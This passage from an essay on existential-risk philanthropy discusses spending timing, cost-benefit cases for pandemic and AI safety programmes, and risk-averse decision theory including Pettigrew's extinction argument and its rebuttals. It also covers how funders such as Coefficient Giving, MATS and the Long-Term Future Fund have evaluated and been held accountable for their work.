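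The case is stronger for broad work that also prevents disasters people already recognise. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, argues that a civilisation that can avoid or handle lesser catastrophes will be better able to deal with a threat of extinction. But preparing for one danger can leave people more exposed to another. *No Place to Hide?* reviews which parts of the world could best withstand nuclear war, pandemics, volcanic eruptions and several other disasters. It finds that isolation, self-sufficiency, good government and decentralisation often help, but that many of these qualities conflict. Australia does well against the widest range of disasters, but even it would need to keep trading with other countries.

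Uncertainty about which danger is greatest favours broad work, and so does having plenty of time. If one danger is much larger than the rest and could arrive within a few years, an organisation has more reason to target it directly.

### Spending now or later

An organisation can also save its money. Founders Pledge considers a few years' delay a minor drawback if it leads to policies based on better research and no catastrophe is likely soon, but favours reforms that work quickly if the risk is urgent.

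A simple calculation shows how urgent the risk has to be. A foundation can spend $10 million now, or invest it at 5% a year above inflation and have $16.3 million in ten years. Let *q* be the probability that it will be too late to help by then. If a dollar removes the same amount of risk at either date, waiting is better only if

(1 − *q*) × 1.63 > 1

which requires *q* to be below about 39%. If ten years of research would also double what each dollar achieves, waiting is better as long as *q* is below about 69%.

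Forecasts of advanced AI affect whether an organisation should spend now or save, because the arrival of advanced AI might end the opportunity to make it safe. Shulman and Thornley cite a 2022 survey of AI researchers that gave a 50% chance, by 2059, of machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. Spread evenly over 37 years, that is about 14% per decade, low enough to favour saving. A foundation that thinks there is a 50% chance of such machines within ten years should spend its money on AI safety now, unless it expects waiting to make its spending much more effective. Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated progress in AI, so the 2059 date is a poor reason to wait.

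Expecting advanced AI soon also affects what a foundation should fund. Training new professors or reforming a constitution may take twenty years to reduce any risk, which is too slow if the decisive period is five years away. Testing existing AI systems or drafting emergency rules could help sooner. The foundation might still hold back part of its budget, because researchers can study some problems properly only once the most dangerous systems exist. If it expects AI to take longer, it has more reason to train people early, since they can then train others.

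### What ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports

Private money can pay for only some of this work. Sempere guessed that people who want to reduce existential risk have between $3 billion and $15 billion. Shulman and Thornley propose a US government programme, justified by its benefits to people now alive, that would cost up to $400 billion over ten years.

One calculation starts from Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: existential risks of 10% from AI and 3% from engineered pandemics, and a 5% chance of full-scale nuclear war. If these are independent and each would kill at least five billion people, the total risk of a global catastrophe is 1 − 0.9 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 17%. Spread evenly over the century, that is 1.85% per decade. An American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years is then about 1%, roughly ten times their chance of dying in a car accident.

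About $300 billion of the $320 billion in itemised costs would go to preventing pandemics, including a network to detect new pathogens in wastewater. Shulman and Thornley allow up to $10 billion each for nuclear risk and AI. The benefits to Americans already alive would alone cover the programme's cost if it reduced risk by 0.077 percentage points, or about 4% of the decade's total risk. Shulman and Thornley cautiously assume a reduction of 0.1 points.

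Their best guess is a reduction of 0.5 percentage points. With that figure, a value of $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3%, the benefits are about $8 trillion, or twenty times the cost. The case for the pandemic spending doesn't depend on forecasts of unprecedented disasters. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. If a pandemic that bad happens about once a century, the annual risk is 1%, and cutting it by a fifth is worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the pandemic part of the programme would cost. That frequency is based on a single pandemic, which is weak evidence, but estimates of extinction risk have no past cases to draw on.

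A longtermist's list of projects would differ in three ways:

- It would include refuges where a small group could survive and rebuild civilisation. These would save few people now alive, but they could prevent a global catastrophe from becoming an existential one.
- It would include work on AI and pandemics that costs too much to pass a cost-benefit test.
- It would give less priority to nuclear war, which Ord thinks is fifty times as likely to happen as to cause an existential catastrophe. Nuclear war is also a risk factor, however, so preventing one would lower other risks too.

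Shulman and Thornley think governments could accept their list because it asks people to pay for little beyond their own safety. US agencies have had to compare the costs and benefits of major regulations since the 1980s. A strongly longtermist policy might mean cutting pensions and medical care, and voters would soon reject it. Governments could still build refuges if enough people wanted them for moral reasons. If each American were willing to pay $5, that would provide $1.65 billion a year. Countries could also share the cost of projects too expensive for any one of them.

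Shulman and Thornley claim that this policy would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strongly longtermist one, partly because each project reduces the benefit of others. In their example, there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that this leads to an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. Safer research would halve the first probability, and a detection network would halve the second. Either project alone would remove 0.5 percentage points of risk, but adding the other would remove only another 0.25. Returns diminish in this example, but the remaining opportunities need not be small, since a longtermist would still value a reduction of 0.25 percentage points (25 basis points) very highly. The claim therefore depends on their judgement that the best projects for reducing existential risk also pass the ordinary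 test.

If they are right, an organisation's two good options are persuading governments to pay for projects that pass and funding those that governments won't. A $10 million campaign that made the government one percentage point more likely to adopt the whole programme would reduce global catastrophic risk by an expected 0.1 basis points, at a cost of $100 million per basis point. The one percentage point is an assumption, and existential risk would fall by less.

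### Attitudes to risk

The comparisons so far rank projects by expected value, but many decision theorists think that people may reasonably be more cautious. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, gives the example of a birdwatcher choosing between two nature reserves. At the first she is certain to see 49 new species, and at the second she has a 50% chance of seeing 100 and a 50% chance of seeing none. Each new species gives her equal pleasure, so the second reserve has the higher expected value, but it seems rational to choose the first.

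Pettigrew uses a theory by the philosopher Lara Buchak that allows this choice. It replaces the probability *x* of doing at least as well as a given outcome with a smaller, adjusted probability, such as *x*^*k* with *k* above 1. An outcome's weight is the adjusted probability of doing at least that well, minus the adjusted probability of doing better. If *k* is 1.5, a 50% chance of the best outcome gets a weight of 0.5^1.5, or about 0.35. The birdwatcher would then value the second reserve as much as a guaranteed 35 species.

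He applies the theory to four possible futures, measuring value in years of extremely happy life:

| Future | Value | Probability | Weight if *k* is 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 32 million |
| Long but mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10¹¹ | About 99% | About 98.5% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1% | About 1.5% |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 6.7 million |

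A charity that lowers the risk of extinction by one in 100,000 (a tenth of a basis point) makes the other three futures proportionally more likely. Judged by expected value, this is an excellent result, adding about a billion years of happy life. But when *k* is 1.5, the miserable future has almost five times the weight of the happy one, although it is a hundred times less likely. Making both slightly more likely therefore does more harm than good, and under the theory, the better choice is a charity that brings about a painless end to humanity. On these figures, the choice changes when *k* passes about 1.4.

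Pettigrew also argues that the conclusion may apply to people who aren't cautious themselves. He imagines a mountaineer who leads seven others on one rope and has to decide whether to attempt a dangerous climb. Five of the eight would take the risk, but he thinks she should turn back. When a choice could seriously harm others, he argues, we should give extra weight to the more cautious among them. Most people are averse to risk, and future people probably will be too.

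He doesn't recommend extinction, and leaves open whether his argument shows that something is wrong with its utilitarian assumptions. The result also depends on those assumptions. If art, knowledge and other achievements made the happy future about two and a half to three times as valuable, without making the miserable one any worse, preventing extinction would again be the better choice with *k* at 1.5.

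Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, suggest a more natural explanation of why many people think the mountaineer should turn back: it seems wrong to expose others to a serious risk of harm without their consent. They don't claim that there is such a duty, only that the intuition gives little support to Pettigrew's principle. They also show that deferring to future people's attitudes can give contradictory advice. Suppose a couple could have a child now, who would be either very happy or very unhappy and would grow up cautious. Or they could wait and have a different child, who would certainly be fairly satisfied but would grow up to love risk. Whichever child they have, that child's attitude would have favoured the other choice, because a cautious person would prefer the certain outcome and a risk-lover would prefer the gamble.

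Mogensen (2024) reaches a similar conclusion in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*. He argues that respecting people's attitudes to risk means working out how good a gamble is for each person by their own standards before combining the results. This is impossible for someone who exists in only some of the outcomes, because they have no level of well-being in the rest. Almost any decision about extinction affects who will exist, so Mogensen thinks this kind of respect may be irrelevant to such decisions.

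These replies don't help an organisation whose own leaders are averse to risk. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh suggest a more practical approach for them, which is to work directly on preventing a miserable future. In Pettigrew's example, the charity that promotes extinction lowers the chance of misery by only about one hundred-thousandth of its current level. A project that made permanent totalitarianism less likely could easily lower it more, without also preventing good futures. Painless extinction is also unrealistic, because people will go on having children. Trying to cause extinction by war or disease could leave survivors in a much worse world, which is the outcome a cautious person most wants to avoid.

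A risk-averse organisation could therefore reasonably move money from preventing extinction to preventing permanent tyranny. Preventing tyranny would still reduce existential risk as Bostrom and Ord define it, but it would not count towards a goal that covered only extinction.

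## How have organisations with this goal judged their own progress?

The Legal Priorities Project, a group of lawyers concerned with existential risk and future generations, mapped the steps between its daily work and its final goal to help it judge later whether its projects had worked. Bliss (2024) describes this map in *Existential Advocacy*, after observing the group's meetings and interviewing 53 people in the field. The final goal was a world in which "humanity's long-term potential is safeguarded". The group considered this "far too vague to guide our decision-making", but kept it as the point that every earlier step had to lead to.

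The lawyers wanted policymakers to know and value research on existential risk. For that they needed relationships with policymakers and colleagues in policy careers, which in turn required contacts with groups already doing advocacy. They could observe all these steps, but not the final step they were meant to lead to.

### What organisations count

Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, funds work on global health, animal welfare, AI and pandemics. In its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger lists its biggest successes. He writes that its health grants have saved over 100,000 lives and that its animal welfare work has improved the lives of over three billion farm animals. For AI, he writes that the foundation "jumpstarted the field of AI safety and security" from 2015, but he does not estimate how much this reduced risk.

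Berger's main evidence is the growth of groups that the foundation supported early. In 2019 it gave $250,000 to what became MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers whose first cohort had five fellows. MATS now runs several cohorts of around 100 and admits 4–7% of applicants. It reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. This is a good result for a training programme, but people able to win a place might have entered the field anyway, and Berger gives no comparable figure for the applicants MATS turned down.

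Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* also reports the foundation's spending. It committed $168 million to AI safety, security and training in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and in September 2026 it expected to pass $1 billion for the year. Its biosecurity grants rose from $30 million to $65 million and then to over $150 million. The head of this work calls the dollar figures "a proxy" for finding more good opportunities and funding them faster, but they don't measure whether the grants succeeded. In 2021, Linch suggested that reducing existential risk by one basis point is worth $100 million to $1 billion. If that is right, $1 billion of grants has to reduce the risk by between one and ten basis points to justify itself. Neither document contains an estimate of how much the grants reduce the risk.

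Other funders publish similar totals. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, directed over $50 million to more than 50 projects in 2025. Founders Pledge reports that its programme on catastrophic risks received $10.8 million in contributions that year and had 15 grantees, and that giving rose 277%. The Long-Term Future Fund, which EA Funds ran from 2017 until August 2026, made over 820 grants worth just under $35 million, an average of about $43,000 each.

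For several years, 80,000 Hours measured its progress mainly by counting career changes, which it called "significant plan changes", and weighting each one by how much good it expected the change to do. The total therefore depended heavily on the organisation's own opinion of which careers reduce risk.

Research centres tend to describe their activities. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which wants to prevent suffering on a vast scale, describes its research on cooperation between powerful AI systems, its efforts to build a community of researchers, and its grants. CSER has also published regular reports on its work.

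### Why organisations have changed course

Some of these organisations have changed their strategies substantially in response to evidence. Berger writes that he used to doubt whether work on AI was as important or tractable as his colleagues thought. Each year he half expected AI progress to slow down, but it continued. He now says that people who expected AGI soon made much more accurate predictions than he did. The foundation set up a team to plan for the possibility that AI will transform the world within a few years, and its spending on technical AI safety rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025.

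The Legal Priorities Project first focused on engineered pandemics, partly because it thought lawsuits could force laboratories to become safer. Its members considered AI just as worrying but harder to influence through the law. They switched to AI when new legal and political opportunities appeared. 80,000 Hours also decided in 2025 to focus on advanced AI, because it thought AGI might arrive by 2030.

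All three changes were responses to news about the danger or about what people could do. They would have made equal sense whether the organisations' earlier work had achieved a great deal or nothing.

In 2020 MIRI announced that the research it had started in 2017 had largely failed, and this led it to put public communication and policy ahead of research by 2024. Its leaders could tell that the research had failed because they had hoped for particular technical results and had not got them. An organisation that aims only to "build the field" has no comparable way to tell that it has failed.

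Changing course also has a downside. One of Bliss's interviewees thought an organisation had to commit to one path "at least for some time", because otherwise it would change direction every few weeks.

### What outside reviewers could conclude

Sempere (2021), in *Shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations*, tried to find out whether an outsider could put numbers on this kind of work. He read each organisation's publications, asked colleagues for their impressions, and listed the questions that a full estimate would have to answer. He never reached an estimate that would let him rank the organisations. His reviews of four of them got this far:

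| Organisation | What he could establish | What he could not settle |
|---|---|---|
| ALLFED, which works on feeding people after a global disaster | There is a fairly strong case for somebody doing this work | Whether ALLFED does it well and cheaply |
| The UK's All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations | It had attracted 75 parliamentarians and spent about $40,000 on one full-time employee in 2020 | Whether it would ever change government policy, which by its own account it had not yet done |
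| CSER | He valued the work of about 5 of its 23 researchers and was unsure about 4 | Whether people with other priorities would agree |
| The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank in Washington | Its researchers published a great deal and gave thoughtful testimony to Congress | Whether the testimony affected any decision |

The ALLFED review was the most informative, because ALLFED had published a model of its own impact. The model gave a 95% chance that an extra dollar would do more good at ALLFED than in AI safety. Sempere replaced some of the inputs with his own and got about 50%. He strongly disagreed with ALLFED's figures but appreciated that they were specific enough to dispute.

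Sempere had nothing like this for CSER. He skimmed its researchers' past work and sorted the researchers by whether they shared his priorities, a method that commenters called "almost unfairly subjective". CSER's remit also includes catastrophes that humanity could recover from, so a reviewer who cares mainly about the long-term future will rate it lower for work that falls within its remit. Sempere disclosed that his earlier review of 24 grants by the Long-Term Future Fund had contained two significant mistakes and about six minor ones.

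Giving What We Can, which advises donors, reviews the organisations that choose where money goes. In 2023 it examined the Long-Term Future Fund and a fund run by Longview. *Evaluation report — Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund* (Townsend, 2023) describes how the reviewers read Longview's internal procedures and some or all of the reasoning behind six of its past grants or investigations. They checked whether each grant had a clear route to reducing risk, and whether Longview had considered possible harms and what other funders would do. They concluded that its procedures were sound and its grants were plausibly very cost-effective.

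The reviewers could not say how much risk the grants had removed. They had about ten working days for each organisation, and much of that went on planning and correspondence. Experts often disagreed about whether a grant was good or bad, and the field had no agreed measures of success. The reviewers also saw only one project that Longview had considered thoroughly and then not funded, so they had little evidence of how well it rejected weak proposals. They recommended both funds because they knew of no clearly better option. They found no justifiable reason to prefer one to the other, so they split their money equally between them.

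Reviewers can test more when an organisation publishes numbers. Giving What We Can's *Our 2025 evaluations of evaluators* describes a review of the Happier Lives Institute, which rates charities by how much they improve people's well-being. The reviewers recalculated the institute's estimate for the Against Malaria Foundation using assumptions from one of the institute's later reports. The foundation's score rose to about the level of the institute's top charities. This inconsistency was one reason the reviewers decided not to rely on the institute's recommendations yet.

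Both of the funds that Giving What We Can recommended for reducing catastrophic risk are now closing. In EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund at EA Funds*, an outgoing manager explains that the Long-Term Future Fund's record mostly reflects the judgement of particular people. A new team was taking over much of the fund's work, so EA Funds gave the successor a different name, the Transformative AI Fund. For the same reason, Giving What We Can decided that its 2023 review provided too little evidence about the successor.

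In *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*, Giving What We Can reports that it approached eight possible replacements in 2026 and found only one ready for review, a Longview fund for nuclear weapons policy. It plans more reviews in early 2027 and will hold back some donations until then.

### Why nobody rates these charities as GiveWell does

A donor who cares about global health can consult GiveWell's published estimates of what each charity achieves. The online discussion *Why isn't there a charity evaluator for longtermist projects?* suggested several reasons why no such service exists for existential risk. Most of the money came from a few large funders, who for years could afford nearly every good project, so small donors' choices mattered little. People with the right skills preferred to make grants or do the work themselves. People in the field were also on friendly terms, and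 one commenter thought this led to too little candid criticism.

Larks, who wrote annual reviews of AI safety organisations for many years, eventually found them "a huge amount of somewhat painful work" and could not tell how many people they helped. Some donors said the reviews had helped them. The highlight was a mention by Mustafa Suleyman, a founder of DeepMind, but Larks knew of nothing Suleyman had done as a result.

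The participants disagreed most about feedback. One called it essentially impossible to be objective about how much a charity has reduced existential risk. A biosecurity researcher replied that people can test a project's earlier steps. His group wants to identify new pandemics sooner by sequencing genetic material. It can measure how much of a virus appears in its data when a given share of people are infected, and test whether it can recognise a known virus without being told what to look for. The first participant accepted this but pointed out that many guesses remain, such as how likely the next catastrophic pandemic is to involve a pathogen the system can detect, and how much an earlier warning would reduce the risk. Tests like these can therefore help a funder choose between two detection methods, but not between detection and AI safety.

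Another participant tried to make the wider comparison in microdooms. A campaign for a law restricting the training of advanced AI might have a 4% chance of success, and the law might cut the risk from AI by one percentage point. The campaign would then avert 0.04 × 0.01 = 0.0004, or 400 microdooms. To estimate the effect of a year of research by an average MATS fellow, the participant assumed that 3,000 person-years of work had solved 1% of the alignment problem, and that solving all of it was half of what humanity needed to survive. The year of research would then avert 0.5 × 0.01 / 3,000, or about 1.7 microdooms.

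The participant called both estimates terrible but better than nothing. The second assumes that a complete solution would remove 100 percentage points of risk. If the risk from AI is 10%, as Ord thinks, the estimate should be about 0.17. The first is even less reliable, because a bad law could be harmful. If the law raised the risk by five percentage points, the same campaign would add 2,000 microdooms. A critic in the discussion worried that such numbers would mislead donors who did not know how they were made, and wanted charities to publish their own calculations instead. Reviewers could then do for other organisations what Sempere did for ALLFED.

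### Which achievements can the field show?

In another online debate, someone who wanted to persuade sceptical friends asked for concrete examples of people deliberately reducing existential risk. Participants offered these, among others:

- Most of the leading AI companies have teams working on safety and governance, and ideas from AI safety researchers influenced several of them.
- Companies often give outsiders controlled access to their models instead of releasing them completely.
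- The British government's AI strategy has a section on risks from AGI, which one participant credited partly to a think tank's report.
- A 2021 report by the Secretary-General of the United Nations discusses existential risk and proposes ways to represent future generations.
- Researchers have studied how to produce food without normal sunlight, for example from seaweed or natural gas.

The person who had asked could not tell whether the AI examples had reduced existential risk. The same doubt applies to most of the list. A government can mention a danger in a strategy without doing anything about it, and a safety team might make a company confident enough to build something more dangerous. One participant cited a survey and a poll indicating that the food research had reduced existential risk, but these measure only what the respondents believed. The food research is still the strongest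 example, because it is clear how it could save lives. If sunlight failed, people who already knew how to grow enough food would be more likely to survive.

A critic then objected more broadly that people in the movement cite a 17% risk of catastrophe this century to justify devoting their careers to reducing it, but cannot measure how their work lowers that figure. The critic thought they should at least reconsider their approach. A defender answered that nobody can measure the probability of something that can happen only once, and that it is enough to know that the risk is not negligible and that people can meaningfully reduce it. The defender added that the movement was young and most of its members had not yet reached positions where they could change policy. The critic replied that concern for the long-term future had been part of effective altruism almost from the start, and that many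 of the movement's leaders shared it.

The critic specifically doubted that people can meaningfully reduce the risk. The argument that the field is young is better, partly because it leads to a prediction. If the field needed only time, its members should by now hold more senior posts and have helped bring about more policies. Coefficient Giving has funded AI safety for over ten years, and many MATS alumni work at AI companies and government institutes. Critics can reasonably ask what these people have changed, though the answer still won't be a measure of risk reduction in basis points.

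### Who can hold these organisations to account?

People can complain if a charity gives them bed nets with holes, but future generations can't give feedback on work done for them. The lawyers Bliss studied called feedback from living people "external accountability". For their own work they relied on what one of them called "internal accountability", meaning the honesty of their moral reasoning and their commitment to having as much impact as possible. Some doubted that they could claim to represent future people at all. Others thought they could safely assume that future people would want to survive, have their basic needs met and keep their options open.

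Some of the lawyers worried that being accountable only to people who don't exist yet would let them favour their own interests. To guard against this, they reminded one another that the $5,000 spent on an event could have saved a child's life. The reminder is useful, but it relies on the people spending the money to check themselves. Their moral views may also be unusual, as Cremer and Kemp argue about the field in general.

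Funders and the people they fund often know one another too. When the Long-Term Future Fund's managers said they would distribute most of the remaining money through a platform that one of them had founded, the platform waived its fees to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. A commenter approved but thought the fees were a minor issue, because in such a small field many recipients would be friends or former colleagues of the funders. Berger discloses that his wife now works at MATS, the programme he presents as one of his foundation's successes.

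Outside reviewers can also have ties to the organisations they assess, because anyone who knows enough to judge this work is likely to have come to it through people who do it. Giving What We Can had started the Longview fund that it reviewed in 2023 and had written its publicity, though it gave up that role during the review. Bliss began as an outside observer of the Legal Priorities Project and still joins its strategy discussions, which he acknowledges probably affects some of his interpretations.

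Failure may also never become visible. One of Bliss's interviewees said that cutting the chance of an existential catastrophe from 15% to 10% would be a major win. Yet that reduction would change the outcome in only one case in 20, and a reduction of one basis point would change it in only one in 10,000. In all other cases, the outcome would be the same whether an organisation had done excellent work or wasted its money.

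### Remedies

One remedy is to record predictions before the results are known. Coefficient Giving's grantmakers often write down how likely a grant is to meet particular milestones, such as a grantee hiring a researcher within a year. In 2022 the foundation published the results for 743 of these predictions. The probabilities were mostly realistic, but events that staff gave more than a 90% chance happened less often than they expected. The average Brier score was 0.217, slightly better than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. These records show whether grantmakers understand the organisations they fund, but not whether meeting the milestones lowers existential risk.

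An organisation can also state in advance what would make it stop. This is hard for funds that expect a few great successes to make up for many failures, as the Transformative AI Fund does. Suppose one grant in a hundred is a great success. A fund that makes 20 grants has an 82% chance of having no great success, and even after 100 grants the chance is 37%. A rule that closed any fund without a great success in its first 20 grants would therefore close most good funds.

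Stopping rules work better when they concern an earlier step towards reducing risk. A training programme could agree to close if, after three years, its alumni were no more likely to work in the field than applicants it had narrowly rejected. The Long-Term Future Fund had no such rule. It closed because other funders had entered the field and the managers preferred to do other work.

The best evidence that outside review helps comes from global health. In 2023, Giving What We Can identified weaknesses in how GiveWell explained its work, checked its forecasts and handled uncertainty. Two years later, it found progress on all three. Giving What We Can had also told the Long-Term Future Fund to keep better records of its reasons and to answer applicants faster. The new Transformative AI Fund has promised quarterly reports that explain representative grants, the first before the end of 2026,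 and has agreed to a review in early 2027. EA Funds asks donors to judge the fund by those reports.

Coefficient Giving has reduced its internal checks to move faster. A typical grant now needs the approval of only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Twelve days after the first conversation, the foundation approved $10 million for an institute that will encourage mathematicians to work on AI safety. Speed matters a lot if dangerous AI may be only a few years away. But fewer people can now object before the money goes out, which makes later review more important.

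To guard against financial bias, Coefficient Giving announced in October 2026 that it would normally give the Against Malaria Foundation any shares it receives from investing in AI and biosecurity companies. Its staff then have no financial reason to judge those companies favourably, though they may still share the founders' assumptions about what makes the world safer.
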